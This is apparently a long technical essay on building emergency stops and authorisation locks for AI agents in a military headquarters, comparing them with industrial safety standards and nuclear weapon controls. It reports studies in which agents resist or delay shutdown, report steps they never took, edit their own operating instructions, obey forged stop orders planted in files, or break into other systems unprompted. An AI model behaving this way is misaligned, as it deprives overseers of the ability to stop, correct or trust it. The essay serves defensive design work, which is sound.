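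None of it was ready by the middle of 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that national bodies finished commenting on a committee draft of the examples in April, and in late May Belliardi still listed all three parts as in progress. The third edition of IEC 61508 was also in progress. The same IEC committee has a working group on functional safety for defence and has started IEC 63718, a series of standards on industrial agents. Belliardi wants that series to deal with safety and security from the start, and considers the security standards for AI-heavy factories more urgent and further behind than the safety standards.

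## Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

The headquarters can claim SIL 2 for the path from its stop button to the services' refusal only if the agents can't influence that path. This depends first on where the stop acts. A stop can cut off an agent's model, permissions or electricity, and different people control each.

### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts stops into "intervention levels", from the hardware under an AI system to the software and communications it acts through. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical means to carry out the stop and isn't necessarily the AI's developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. At the hardware level, for example, the owner could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

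The table applies this scheme to the headquarters cell, on the assumption that a supplier runs the model in its own data centre and the headquarters runs the orchestrator on local servers. The times are rough estimates.

| Place | Owner | Time to act | What keeps running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The supplier | Minutes to hours, because the officer has to reach the supplier | Accepted orders, and programs the agents have started | Everyone who uses the model, unless the supplier can single out one customer |
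| Orchestrator | The headquarters' software staff | Seconds | The same, and the agents' credentials still work | Very little |
| Credentials | The office that runs the credential service | Seconds | Accepted orders | Any staff program that shares the agents' accounts |
| Tools | The message, supply and drone offices | Seconds with a joint control, minutes by telephone | Accepted orders, and work through any other tool | Very little, if the tools can tell agents from people |
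| Network | The network operators | Seconds to minutes | Accepted orders, and agents on the near side of the cut | Staff traffic on the same link |
| Hardware | Server-room staff, or the supplier | Seconds at a local switch | Accepted orders, and copies on other machines | Every program on those machines, including the agents' working memory |

The agent's tools are probably the best place to start adding a stop, because an agent can turn a convoy around only through the message system. A check in that system also applies to copies of the agent on other machines, whereas a hardware stop works only on machines that somebody has located.

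A stop at the model service works regardless of which tools the agents have, but it can affect many other users. Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned after 19 days. A command that had built its agents on that model would have lost them too.

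Feldgoise and colleagues list what people need to know before they order a stop: where the incident comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism, how to contact them, and how to check that the stop worked. The duty officer has no time to find this out at 02:16, but the headquarters can settle nearly all of it beforehand and post the answers beside the stop button.

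### Why telling the agent to stop is weak

Unlike a typed order to stop, none of these six stops needs the agent's cooperation. The model receives a typed order along with the rest of its input text, and may give it less weight than the unfinished task or treat it as a trick. Researchers disagree widely about how often this happens, partly because they have measured different things.

The highest rates of interference come from a 2025 study in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks and tested whether they would allow a shutdown before finishing. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction to leave it alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *SurvAIval* (2026) that stronger instructions reduced the interference in most models but didn't eliminate it. The 2025 setting was artificial, and newer models have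 since replaced the ones tested.

The much lower rate that Perez cites, about 16%, comes from *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 agents in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no harmful instructions. When a scenario gave the agent a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, it took a risky action 15.8% of the time, compared with 20.9% across all motives. Risky actions were things like deceiving someone or leaking private data, so the 16% doesn't measure how often agents refuse to stop and can't show that the 97% was exaggerated.

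*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only two studies of self-preservation, both using artificial crises. In a test from the same month that comes closer to ordinary work, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents doing programming tasks, including real developers' sessions. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across three sets of tasks, they failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests, and the worst model failed in 11.7% of tests on one set. Some agents confirmed the signature but kept working, citing unfinished work.

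These rates are low for a language model but high for an emergency stop. If each of the 13 headquarters agents had an independent 3.6% chance of ignoring the order, the chance that at least one carried on would be

1 − 0.964¹³ ≈ 0.38

which is too high even for SIL 1. The failures may well not be independent, since the agents probably run the same model, but in that case one weakness could keep all 13 going.

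Zhang and colleagues found higher rates in a different situation, where a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself. In 26.4% of 6,944 trials, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The rate ranged from 4% to 64% across the 15 models. Across types of decision, it was highest, at 69%, for giving up access or computing power, which is roughly what an officer wants from an agent in an emergency. Some of this behaviour was fairly harmless. For example, one model often handed the decision back to the person, which the study counted as delay but many officers would prefer.

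The same trials suggest that stops should happen by default. Self-preservation blocked the step in about 24% of trials when the agent had to carry it out itself, but in below 18% when the step would go ahead unless the agent intervened. Revocation goes further, because it leaves the agent nothing to carry out. An officer should also confirm a stop from the services' own records, because in over 40% of the self-preservation cases the agent promised or reported a step that it never took.

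### Stopping an agent that belongs to someone else

A headquarters may also want to stop an agent whose credentials and servers it doesn't control, such as one that an enemy has sent into its supply website. Its only option might then be to put text where the agent will read it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well this works.

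Web-browsing agents received 550 harmful requests in eight scenarios, such as collecting people's personal details. The second web page each agent visited contained a stop signal. A trial counted as a success if the agent halted as soon as it met the signal and before it did anything harmful. The rates below exclude agents that had already refused the request on their own.

| Stop signal | Average success | Harmless tasks completed when the signal is present |
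|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by a learning algorithm | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best signal stopped one combination of model and agent 98% of the time, but on average it failed more often than it worked. It did much worse against agents whose operators had prepared them to disregard such signals, as an enemy presumably would. Success rates would also be lower in real use, because an agent may never open the page that contains the signal, whereas every agent in the test that hadn't already refused was certain to see it.

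The last column may matter more to a headquarters, because it shows that the two signals that stopped the most malicious agents also disrupted legitimate ones. Agents completed nearly three quarters fewer harmless tasks with the learned text, and almost none with the handwritten command. A headquarters that put either one on its supply website would risk shutting out its own agents and those of its allies. Lee and colleagues ran each test only once and measured the effect on harmless tasks with a single model, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

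### What independence requires

IEC 61511, the standard for automatic shutdowns in process plants, normally requires designers to keep the shutdown system separate from the ordinary control system, so that a fault in the controls can't disable the shutdown. An agent and its orchestrator play the same role as those controls, so the stop shouldn't be one of the orchestrator's functions.

The stop has to be separate from the agent in more than its wiring. The table lists the main requirements and an overlap that could easily be missed in the headquarters.

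| Requirement | Possible hidden overlap |
|---|---|
| Separate credentials | The officer logs in through the identity service that issues the agents' credentials |
| Separate network | The stop command uses a link that the agents can fill with requests |
| Separate power | The stop button and the network switch plug into the same supply |
| Separate administrators | One account can change both the agents' tools and the stop's settings |
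| Separate supplier | One company's software update reaches the agents' platform and the stop on the same night |
| No write access for agents | A sub-agent with maintenance tools can edit the list of credentials that the stop revokes |

The identity service is probably the easiest shared dependency to miss. The headquarters has two ways to halt the agents, a button that revokes their credentials and a switch that cuts their network link. The officer has to log in through the identity service to use the on-screen button, and a network engineer has to log in through it to operate the switch. If the agents' requests overload the service, or someone takes it down for maintenance, both stops fail together. Nobody will include this common-cause failure in a calculation unless somebody has noticed the shared login.

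Staff can look for such links during an exercise by switching off the identity service and trying both stops, then repeating the test with the main power supply and the office network. The repair is fairly cheap in this case. A physical button wired to a small check in front of each service needs no login, and neither does unplugging a network cable by hand.

The ban on write access has to cover everything the stop mechanism reads. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers probed and attacked a group of AI agents for two weeks. The agents could edit the files that contained their own operating instructions, so they could have changed any rule in those files to halt on command. Some agents also need write access to do their jobs. US Army Cyber Command's planned network-defence agents, for instance, would probably have to change firewall rules. A network cut-off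 for these agents needs a separate device, because they could alter one that relied on the same firewall.

Agents can also affect the evidence people use to decide whether to stop them. At 02:11 the headquarters agents sent a drone away from the bridge it was watching. If the duty officer had relied on that drone's camera to check the road, the agents would have unintentionally removed the proof of their own mistake.

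Complete separation is expensive because it requires a second network, supplier and team of administrators, and a small field headquarters may have no room for them. Separate credentials and a ban on write access cost much less and should come first.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous. The attackers reached them over the plant's network, through a computer that engineers used to program them, and installed malware now known as Triton. The US Justice Department later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. According to the indictment, the attackers designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while everything looked normal.

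The attackers' malware caused unintended faults that made the controllers shut the plant down twice, and investigators found the malware after the second shutdown. The controllers helped save the plant by stopping the process when they detected a fault in themselves. They also had a physical key that could prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

A safety system with a network connection is therefore a target itself. An attacker who wanted to misuse the headquarters' agents would have good reason to disable the stop first. The agents might also reach the stop themselves, since OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that they could break into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

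Disconnecting the stop from every network would be safest, but it would make the nightly test with a dummy credential harder to run. One compromise is a one-way data link, so that the stop could run its own tests and send out the results without accepting anything from outside. To change its program, a person would have to turn a key at the device, and an alarm would sound for as long as the key was turned.

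### Forged stops

An enemy who can't disable the stop may try to trigger it. In one of the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, a researcher posed as an agent's owner by copying the owner's display name. The agent noticed the deception in the channel where the two had already been talking. In a new private channel, where it had no record of that conversation, it accepted the researcher's order to shut down and at least began to prepare for it. It also followed orders to delete its memory files and give the impostor administrative access. In a separate experiment, planted instructions led one agent to email another to try to get the second agent to shut down. Shapira and colleagues report individual cases, which don't show how common the problem is.

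Biyani and colleagues measured this on a small scale, with 32 attempts per model. They hid a forged order to halt in files or query results that the agents read during their tasks. The table compares the results with those for genuine requests on the same set of tasks.

| Model | Ignored a genuine, signed stop | Ignored a genuine, unsigned stop | Obeyed a forged stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
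| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that were hardest to fool tended to ignore more genuine orders. Fable 5 obeyed only one forged stop but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones, though it ignored none of those once it could check signatures.

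A digital signature shows that an order came from the right sender and that nobody has altered it. The sender's device uses a private key, which is a secret number, to calculate a signature from the exact text of the order. The receiver holds a matching public key that can check signatures but can't produce them. Each order also needs something new in it, such as a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine stop and send it again during an attack. In the headquarters, the credential service should check the signature, so that the stop doesn't depend on the agents checking it correctly.

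The check takes milliseconds, but the officer may first have to find a smart card, type a PIN and start again after a mistake. If that takes 30 seconds, sending and enforcing the stop takes 40 seconds instead of ten. Each extra step can also fail. If the card has expired, or the officer who carries it is wounded, the service will refuse a genuine order. To prevent this sort of delay, ISO requires that a single action trigger an emergency stop.

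The headquarters can avoid most of the delay by authenticating the button instead of the person. The button would sit in a guarded command post, wired to a sealed box that holds the private key and signs the stop order automatically. Anybody in the room could press it, including an intruder or a panicking visitor, so the officer on duty would have to confirm the stop afterwards with a card. The agents would stay off in the meantime. Stops sent from outside the room would need a named person's signature. Every restart would need one too, because a delay in restarting is usually less dangerous than a delay in stopping.

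How strict this should be depends on the harm a false stop would do. For supply agents with a well-planned safe state, it might mean an hour of slower work by hand. For an air-defence battery, a forged stop could be the opening move of an attack, and it may be worth accepting a few seconds' delay to prevent one. (Designers of nuclear weapons use special signal patterns to keep accidental signals from having any effect.)

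### Off-switches in the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the stop inside the AI chip, where software would have great difficulty reaching it. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would perform a simple, essential operation, such as routing data, only while it has permission.

When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authorising body, which returns a licence signed for that number alone. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. It stops working when the allowance reaches zero. To get around this, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

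The blocks would take up little room on a chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

However, the design is slow as an emergency stop. The authorising body can stop a chip only by declining to renew its licence. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt legitimate work. Even with one-day licences, a chip would run for another 12 hours on average after the decision to stop it, but the headquarters has four minutes to save its convoy. Petrie designed the blocks mainly for stolen or diverted chips in unknown places, where an off signal can't reliably reach them. The blocks also can't distinguish an agent from any other program on the same chip.

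Attackers would also target the signing keys. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to act together to use a key. Special hardware for storing keys would help, but perhaps less than buyers expect. A security expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every such device they had got hold of.

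Nobody can buy a chip with these blocks yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found enforcement built into chips among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, even the faster schedule would not make them widespread until the middle of 2032. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technology's readiness as low, the grade they give ideas without working prototypes, but rate the readiness of data-centre controls as high.

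*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a practical reason to keep the two kinds of hardware apart: tightening the security of an on-chip mechanism can delay or change the whole AI chip, which manufacturers have little commercial reason to accept. A headquarters with its own AI servers can already fit their power supply with a contactor, which is a heavy-duty electrical switch. It would cut the power in well under a second, and an electrician could test it. For a model in a supplier's data centre, the headquarters would need the supplier to install the switch and answer calls at any hour.

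## How nuclear weapons are kept from unauthorised use

Petrie proposes off-switches for AI chips that would start with an allowance of zero and keep the chip from working until a licence arrived. Since the 1960s, designers of nuclear weapons have similarly tried to ensure that a bomb stays inert until the right people order its use. Some of their methods would suit the most serious actions an agent can take.

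### Always and never

Insiders call the aim the always/never rule. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon has to work every time the president orders its use and must not go off in any other circumstances. The first half is positive control and the second is negative control. (US manuals also use "positive control" more loosely, for firm control of a weapon in general.)

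The political scientist Peter Feaver described a dilemma between ensuring that nuclear weapons always work when ordered and ensuring that they are never used without authorisation, because strengthening one tends to weaken the other. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives an example of each. A government that lets field commanders decide when to fire can respond quickly to a surprise attack, but more people can then start a nuclear war by mistake. A government that requires several layers of approval avoids this, but an enemy might destroy its leaders or weapons before the approvals come through.

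Leaders don't fire nuclear weapons themselves, so every nuclear state must at some point give lower-level crews the ability to fire them. Arceneaux sorts states by whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. Russia and North Korea fall into the early-crisis group and China into the late-crisis group. Handing over early in a crisis is risky because states release the locks just as both sides become unsure what the other is doing. A headquarters could make the same mistake by widening its AI agents' permissions at the start of an attack, when false reports are most likely.

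In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish the legal authority to use a weapon from the physical ability to use it. In most nuclear states, the authority is held much higher in the hierarchy than the ability, and the controls exist to stop people who have only the ability from using the weapon. A valid credential gives an AI agent the ability to do everything the credential allows, whatever its commanders intended.

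### Nothing to interrupt

The controls on a stored nuclear weapon only have to keep it inactive. They therefore have no process safety time to meet, unlike an emergency stop, which has to halt a moving machine before it does harm.

A broken connection is also less dangerous with nuclear weapons than with AI agents. If the duty officer's command to revoke the agents' credentials doesn't get through, the agents keep running, but if the line that carries a launch code fails, the weapon stays inert. (Engineers normally wire factory emergency stops on the same principle, so that a broken line stops the machine.) Most breakdowns therefore leave negative control (preventing unauthorised use) intact. They weaken positive control (ensuring that authorised use is possible), which is why nuclear forces spend so much on communications that can survive an attack.

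### Codes and pairs of people

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or attached to a weapon. The weapon can't be armed until someone enters the right code. Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) explains that PALs separate possession of a weapon from permission to use it. The United States first fitted them in the 1960s, to weapons it kept overseas. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) claims only that PALs delay a person who is deliberately trying to set off a weapon, so guards still have to arrive before the delay runs out.

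The crew of a land-based missile also can't launch it until headquarters transmits a launch code, and bomber crews need an external code to complete a circuit before they can use their weapons. In 1990, Frankel complained that weapons on US naval vessels relied on human procedures alone. Submarine crews, who can be out of contact for long periods, now need an external code too.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authentication codes, which prove that an order comes from somebody entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock the weapon. An AI agent's credential usually serves both purposes, so a program that copies it gets both the agent's identity and its access.

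The two-person rule requires at least two approved people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Some states split a code in half or require two simultaneous movements. Others run two chains of command, such as one for launchers and another for warheads. By the US standard, a second approval wouldn't count if it came from a clerk who doesn't understand the order. Approval from a second copy of the agent's model shouldn't count either, because it would probably make the same mistake as the first.

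Two further devices disable the weapon to prevent unauthorised use. Command disablement lets a person cripple essential parts without an explosion, which would be useful if an enemy were about to overrun the site. An active protection system senses tampering and automatically damages or destroys critical components, so a false alarm would disable a working weapon. Not every US weapon has either device.

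### Goldsboro, 1961

Codes and guards protect weapons against people, but a plane crash can bypass both. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) draws on a declassified report by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. As the aircraft came apart, it pulled out safety pins that a person normally had to remove, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to arming.

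One bomb came down by parachute, much as it would have in an attack. A switch still set to "safe" kept it from detonating. The other fell freely, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned this bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside the switch. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that a single "dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (KVPR, 2013). Switches of the same type had failed in other incidents.

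Donnell (2011) concludes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that an accident can resemble intended use. A bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft moves much like one that a crew drops on purpose, so sensors that measure only the fall can't distinguish the two. The headquarters agents had the same problem with the armoured column, because a false report and a true one produce the same orders.

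Engineers had also made comforting assumptions about damage, for example that a short circuit would turn a bomb into a dud. Later tests showed that damaged cables and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could carry electricity towards the firing circuits.

### Keeping electricity from the detonators

After further accidents, Sandia developed a design called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It relies on the fact that a modern weapon can't produce its intended nuclear explosion unless electrical energy reaches certain parts.

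The designers put those parts inside a barrier that blocks lightning, power surges and other stray electricity. The space inside is called the exclusion region, and the principle is called **isolation**.

A completely sealed weapon would never work, so the barrier has gateways called stronglinks, which are switches that stay locked through crashes, fires and high voltages. Each unlocks only for a particular pattern of pulses that nature and ordinary electronics are very unlikely to produce, a property called **incompatibility**.

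A weapon normally achieves **independence** by having two stronglinks with different patterns, so that a flaw in one leaves the other locked. The first opens for a signal that the weapon doesn't contain and a person has to enter. The second opens when sensors detect the expected flight, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and its return. At Goldsboro, the fall alone could satisfy much of the arming sequence, but in the newer design a fall leaves the first stronglink shut.

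A hot enough fire will eventually destroy even a stronglink. The designers therefore include a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature. This is **inoperability**. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares the two parts to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire. The weapon stays safe as long as

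time until the weaklink fails < time until the stronglinks fail

The two parts ideally sit side by side, so that the same heat reaches both. Engineers then don't need to know how the fire started or how long it will burn, because the weaklink's failure follows from the properties of its material.

This means the design does not depend on a list of possible accidents. In 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. Wolfgang notes that the original designers had not anticipated such a combination of extreme cold and intense heat. Any list would have left out something like this, so Sandia's engineers now have to show that a weapon is safe without a precise description of the accident.

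### A signal that only a person can supply

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes how the human signal works. The signal is a fixed sequence of 24 steps, each of type A or type B. Steel teeth inside the stronglink represent the correct order. Each correct step moves the mechanism forward one position, and a single wrong step locks it.

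If damaged wiring produced As and Bs at random, the chance of getting all 24 right would be

(1/2)²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 17 million. But damaged wiring isn't random. A loose connection might repeat the same pulse, or alternate between the two. The engineers therefore choose a sequence that repeats and changes irregularly, so that any such habit makes the correct order less likely than chance would.

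The cables and computers between the operator and the weapon could do almost anything in a crash, and testing them for every accident would be impossible. Mueller and colleagues instead require that this equipment never contain the pattern the weapon uses. The equipment passes on one step at a time, treats every step alike and stores none of the sequence. To check this, an engineer asks which components would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any such component holds some information about the pattern and has to be redesigned.

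The pattern is kept on a separate object, such as a memory plug or a smart card, which the operator inserts only when the weapon is about to be used. A keyboard is less safe. In one system, the operator typed eight characters and a program expanded them into 47 steps, so a single keystroke or fault could produce several correct steps at once.

Mueller and colleagues also reject circuits that try to detect and block signals sent by mistake, because the accident that sends the signal may break the circuit too. A model that reads an agent's requests and blocks the bad ones has the same weakness. Such a model may be worth having, but the safety of a grave action shouldn't depend on it.

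The pattern usually isn't classified. It protects against accidents and against what the Sandia engineers call the "friendly fiddler", a well-meaning person who presses the wrong thing. PALs and guards protect against a determined adversary.

### One in a billion and one in a million

In 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the military committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, specified limits on the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation. The chance may be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in ordinary storage and handling, and at most one in a million in an accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it, and cover only detonations that release more energy than four pounds of TNT.

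These limits are far stricter than the ones for industrial stops. If a weapon lasts 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, one in a billion per lifetime works out at

10⁻⁹ / 263,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour

The strictest figure in SIL 4, the highest industrial level, is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is some 260,000 times looser.

Designers reach the limits by multiplying. In an accident, they assume that an ordinary safety switch inside the weapon has already failed. Each of the two stronglinks then has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening wrongly, so the chance that both do is

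10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

In ordinary conditions the third switch still works, which brings the chance down to 10⁻⁹. It would be almost impossible to verify that a single switch had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing. According to Wolfgang, the tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than anyone would ever build for the weapons.

Common-cause failures matter here too. If one in a thousand stronglink failures opened both stronglinks, the risk in an accident would double to two in a million and exceed the limit.

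The accident record can't show whether the weapons meet these limits. The United States counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation, but some of the weapons didn't have their nuclear material installed. Even if we treat all 32 accidents as passed tests, the chance of detonation per accident could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's own review found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the older weapons were in an accident, and singled out four types for urgent attention. The Department of Defense now states that every US warhead meets the limits. The best support for that claim is the design argument because, as Donnell concedes, nobody can establish this kind of safety by testing.

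### Locking the drone-tasking service

At 02:11 in the headquarters example, an agent sent a surveillance drone away from the bridge it was watching. The drone-tasking service accepted the request because the agent's credential allowed it. If the service instead treated leaving a watch post as a locked action, agents could still move idle drones and adjust cameras freely.

| Principle | In the weapon | In the drone-tasking service |
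|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A barrier keeps stray electricity from the critical parts | Orders to leave a watch post can reach the drone only through one small gate |
| Incompatibility | The first stronglink needs a pattern that a person inserts | The gate needs a signature from a card that the drone operator keeps away from the network |
| Independence | The second stronglink needs the right flight path | A second lock, on different hardware, opens only when another drone is over the bridge |
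| Inoperability | The weaklink fails before the stronglinks do | The gate keeps its own key in memory that goes blank if it loses power or someone opens the case, and without that key no order gets through |

When the agent makes its request, the service shows the operator the drone's current task and the proposed one, using its own records instead of the agent's summary. The operator hasn't inserted the card, so the drone keeps watching the bridge. At 02:16 the duty officer sees that the road is empty, and the operator rejects the request.

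At 02:11, the drone would have stayed where it was whether the request came from a false sensor report, text planted by an enemy or a fault in the model, and nobody had to detect the problem first. The headquarters therefore has to decide which of an agent's actions are grave, but it doesn't need to predict every way the agent could go wrong.

The pattern of a nuclear weapon's unique signal can be public because the signal guards against accidents such as lightning strikes, but an agent could copy any fixed pattern it came across. The card therefore signs each order separately, with a signature that covers the exact drone, destination and time, so that an agent can't reuse it.

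The second lock depends on conditions at the bridge. An agent could open it by sending an idle drone there, but that drone would then keep watch over the bridge. If the nearest idle drone were six minutes away and the column turned out to be real, the first drone would leave at least six minutes late. The commander could let two people override the second lock together, which would restore some positive control but weaken negative control.

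A signature proves that a person meant to give the order, but the person can be wrong. An operator who believed the false report would have inserted the card. Nuclear forces have the same weakness. In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, credit his judgement with averting a nuclear war. If Soviet leaders had believed the warning and ordered a launch, the locks would have opened because the order would have been genuine.

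### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear locks control an act that no state has ordered in war since 1945, whereas the headquarters agents make 60 requests an hour. If one request in 50 were grave, the operator would need the card about 29 times a day, which is tolerable. If every request needed the card, the operator would have to insert it once a minute and would soon leave it in the reader, much as staff at the plant hit by the Triton attack did with their safety key.

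It is also harder to decide which of an AI agent's actions are grave. A nuclear detonation is always grave, but moving a drone is usually routine. Some harm involves no grave action, as when agents raise a fuel reserve by 2% a day.

A nuclear weapon has only a few openings to guard, and engineers can inspect them all. An agent that can't move a drone through the tasking service, however, might use the message system to tell the drone's crew to move it by hand, and the message would look like any other order. To close this route, the crew would have to refuse any order to move the drone off its watch post unless the operator had signed it.

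Doing nothing is safe for a bomb in storage, but often not for an agent. For example, an air-defence battery may be destroyed while it waits for an authorisation card.

Perhaps the deepest difference is that weaklinks rely on physics. A material melts at a known temperature in any fire, but software doesn't fail so predictably. A programming error can leave a gate open as easily as shut, and damage to one server doesn't affect a copy of the agent on another. Memory that goes blank without power is about the closest equivalent, and that is a property of the hardware. Unlike a fire, an agent that fails to get a request through one way may also try others. The one-in-a-million figure therefore can't be applied to the drone gate, even if its builders copy the weapon's design faithfully. They would have to rely instead on very simple code, long runs of tests and evidence that the agents can't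 reach that code.

### After the launch

All of these controls act before launch. Once a nuclear missile is in the air, nobody can recall or disable it. Test missiles often carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile goes off course. According to Allen and Levin, US Strategic Air Command refused to put them on operational missiles because the Soviet Union might learn how to trigger them and destroy the whole force in flight. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to make every effort to destroy or disarm any weapon they launched by accident. Frankel found in 1990 that the US government had never deployed the means to do so.

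Frankel proposed fitting nuclear missiles with mechanisms to destroy them after launch. Satellites or radar would detect a launch, and a control centre would check whether it was authorised. If it wasn't, the centre would send the missile a destruct code by satellite. Disarming the warhead without a visible sign would be cheaper, but the country under threat has to see that the missile has been destroyed, or it may retaliate anyway.

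The code would be a random number of 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities. Even if the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy guessing the code would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. Theft is a more serious danger, so Frankel would divide the codes among several centres and add a second, "disable" code. Leaders who had irrevocably decided to attack could send the disable code to switch off the destruct mechanism permanently, which would make a stolen destruct code useless.

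Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea because it would make their weapons more complex and less reliable, though some preferred it to PALs. Another worry is that leaders might be more willing to launch a missile they could call back. Frankel thinks such a gamble is unlikely, given history, but notes that the system would make launching on warning alone more credible, because leaders would gain about 20 minutes to check whether the attack was real. That added credibility looks like a drawback, because the extra time helps only if the recall works.

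Allen and Levin revived the proposal in 2024. They argue that modern encryption can protect the link and that the Pentagon should build it into Sentinel, its programme to replace land-based missiles. Their case is strong when the threat is jamming or guesswork, but weaker when it is a spy or a tampered chip. They acknowledge that it assumes secure electronics.

The convoy in the headquarters example is like a launched missile, because no lock on the agents can affect drivers who already have their orders. A recall needs a code that the drivers can check and the enemy can't forge. But a forged recall would do much less harm to a convoy, which can set out again, than to a missile, which would be destroyed in flight. The fear of sabotage that has kept recall systems off nuclear missiles is therefore a much weaker reason to send out a convoy without a way to recall it.

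## Permission that expires, and what to do when contact is lost

A command to stop an agent works only if it reaches the agent. A headquarters can avoid this weakness by giving the agent a lease, which is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. The agent then stops if no renewal arrives.

### Halting by silence

The idea is older than computers. A train driver has to keep pressing a dead-man's handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver releases it. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall in Australia had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train derailed at high speed and seven people died. To guard against this, many trains also have a device that makes the driver respond to a prompt periodically.

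A watchdog timer, a countdown that a program has to keep resetting, does a similar job inside a computer. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the machine restarts. Programs on separate machines use heartbeats, which are short messages sent at regular intervals. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a format for agents' status reports in which a server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, which allows for one lost heartbeat.

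Neither of these helps against an agent that is running normally but doing the wrong thing, because the agent sends the signal. The headquarters agents would have sent normal heartbeats from 02:10 to 02:16 while they acted on the false report. A stop mechanism needs a heartbeat that comes from the people in charge, like the pressure of the driver's hand.

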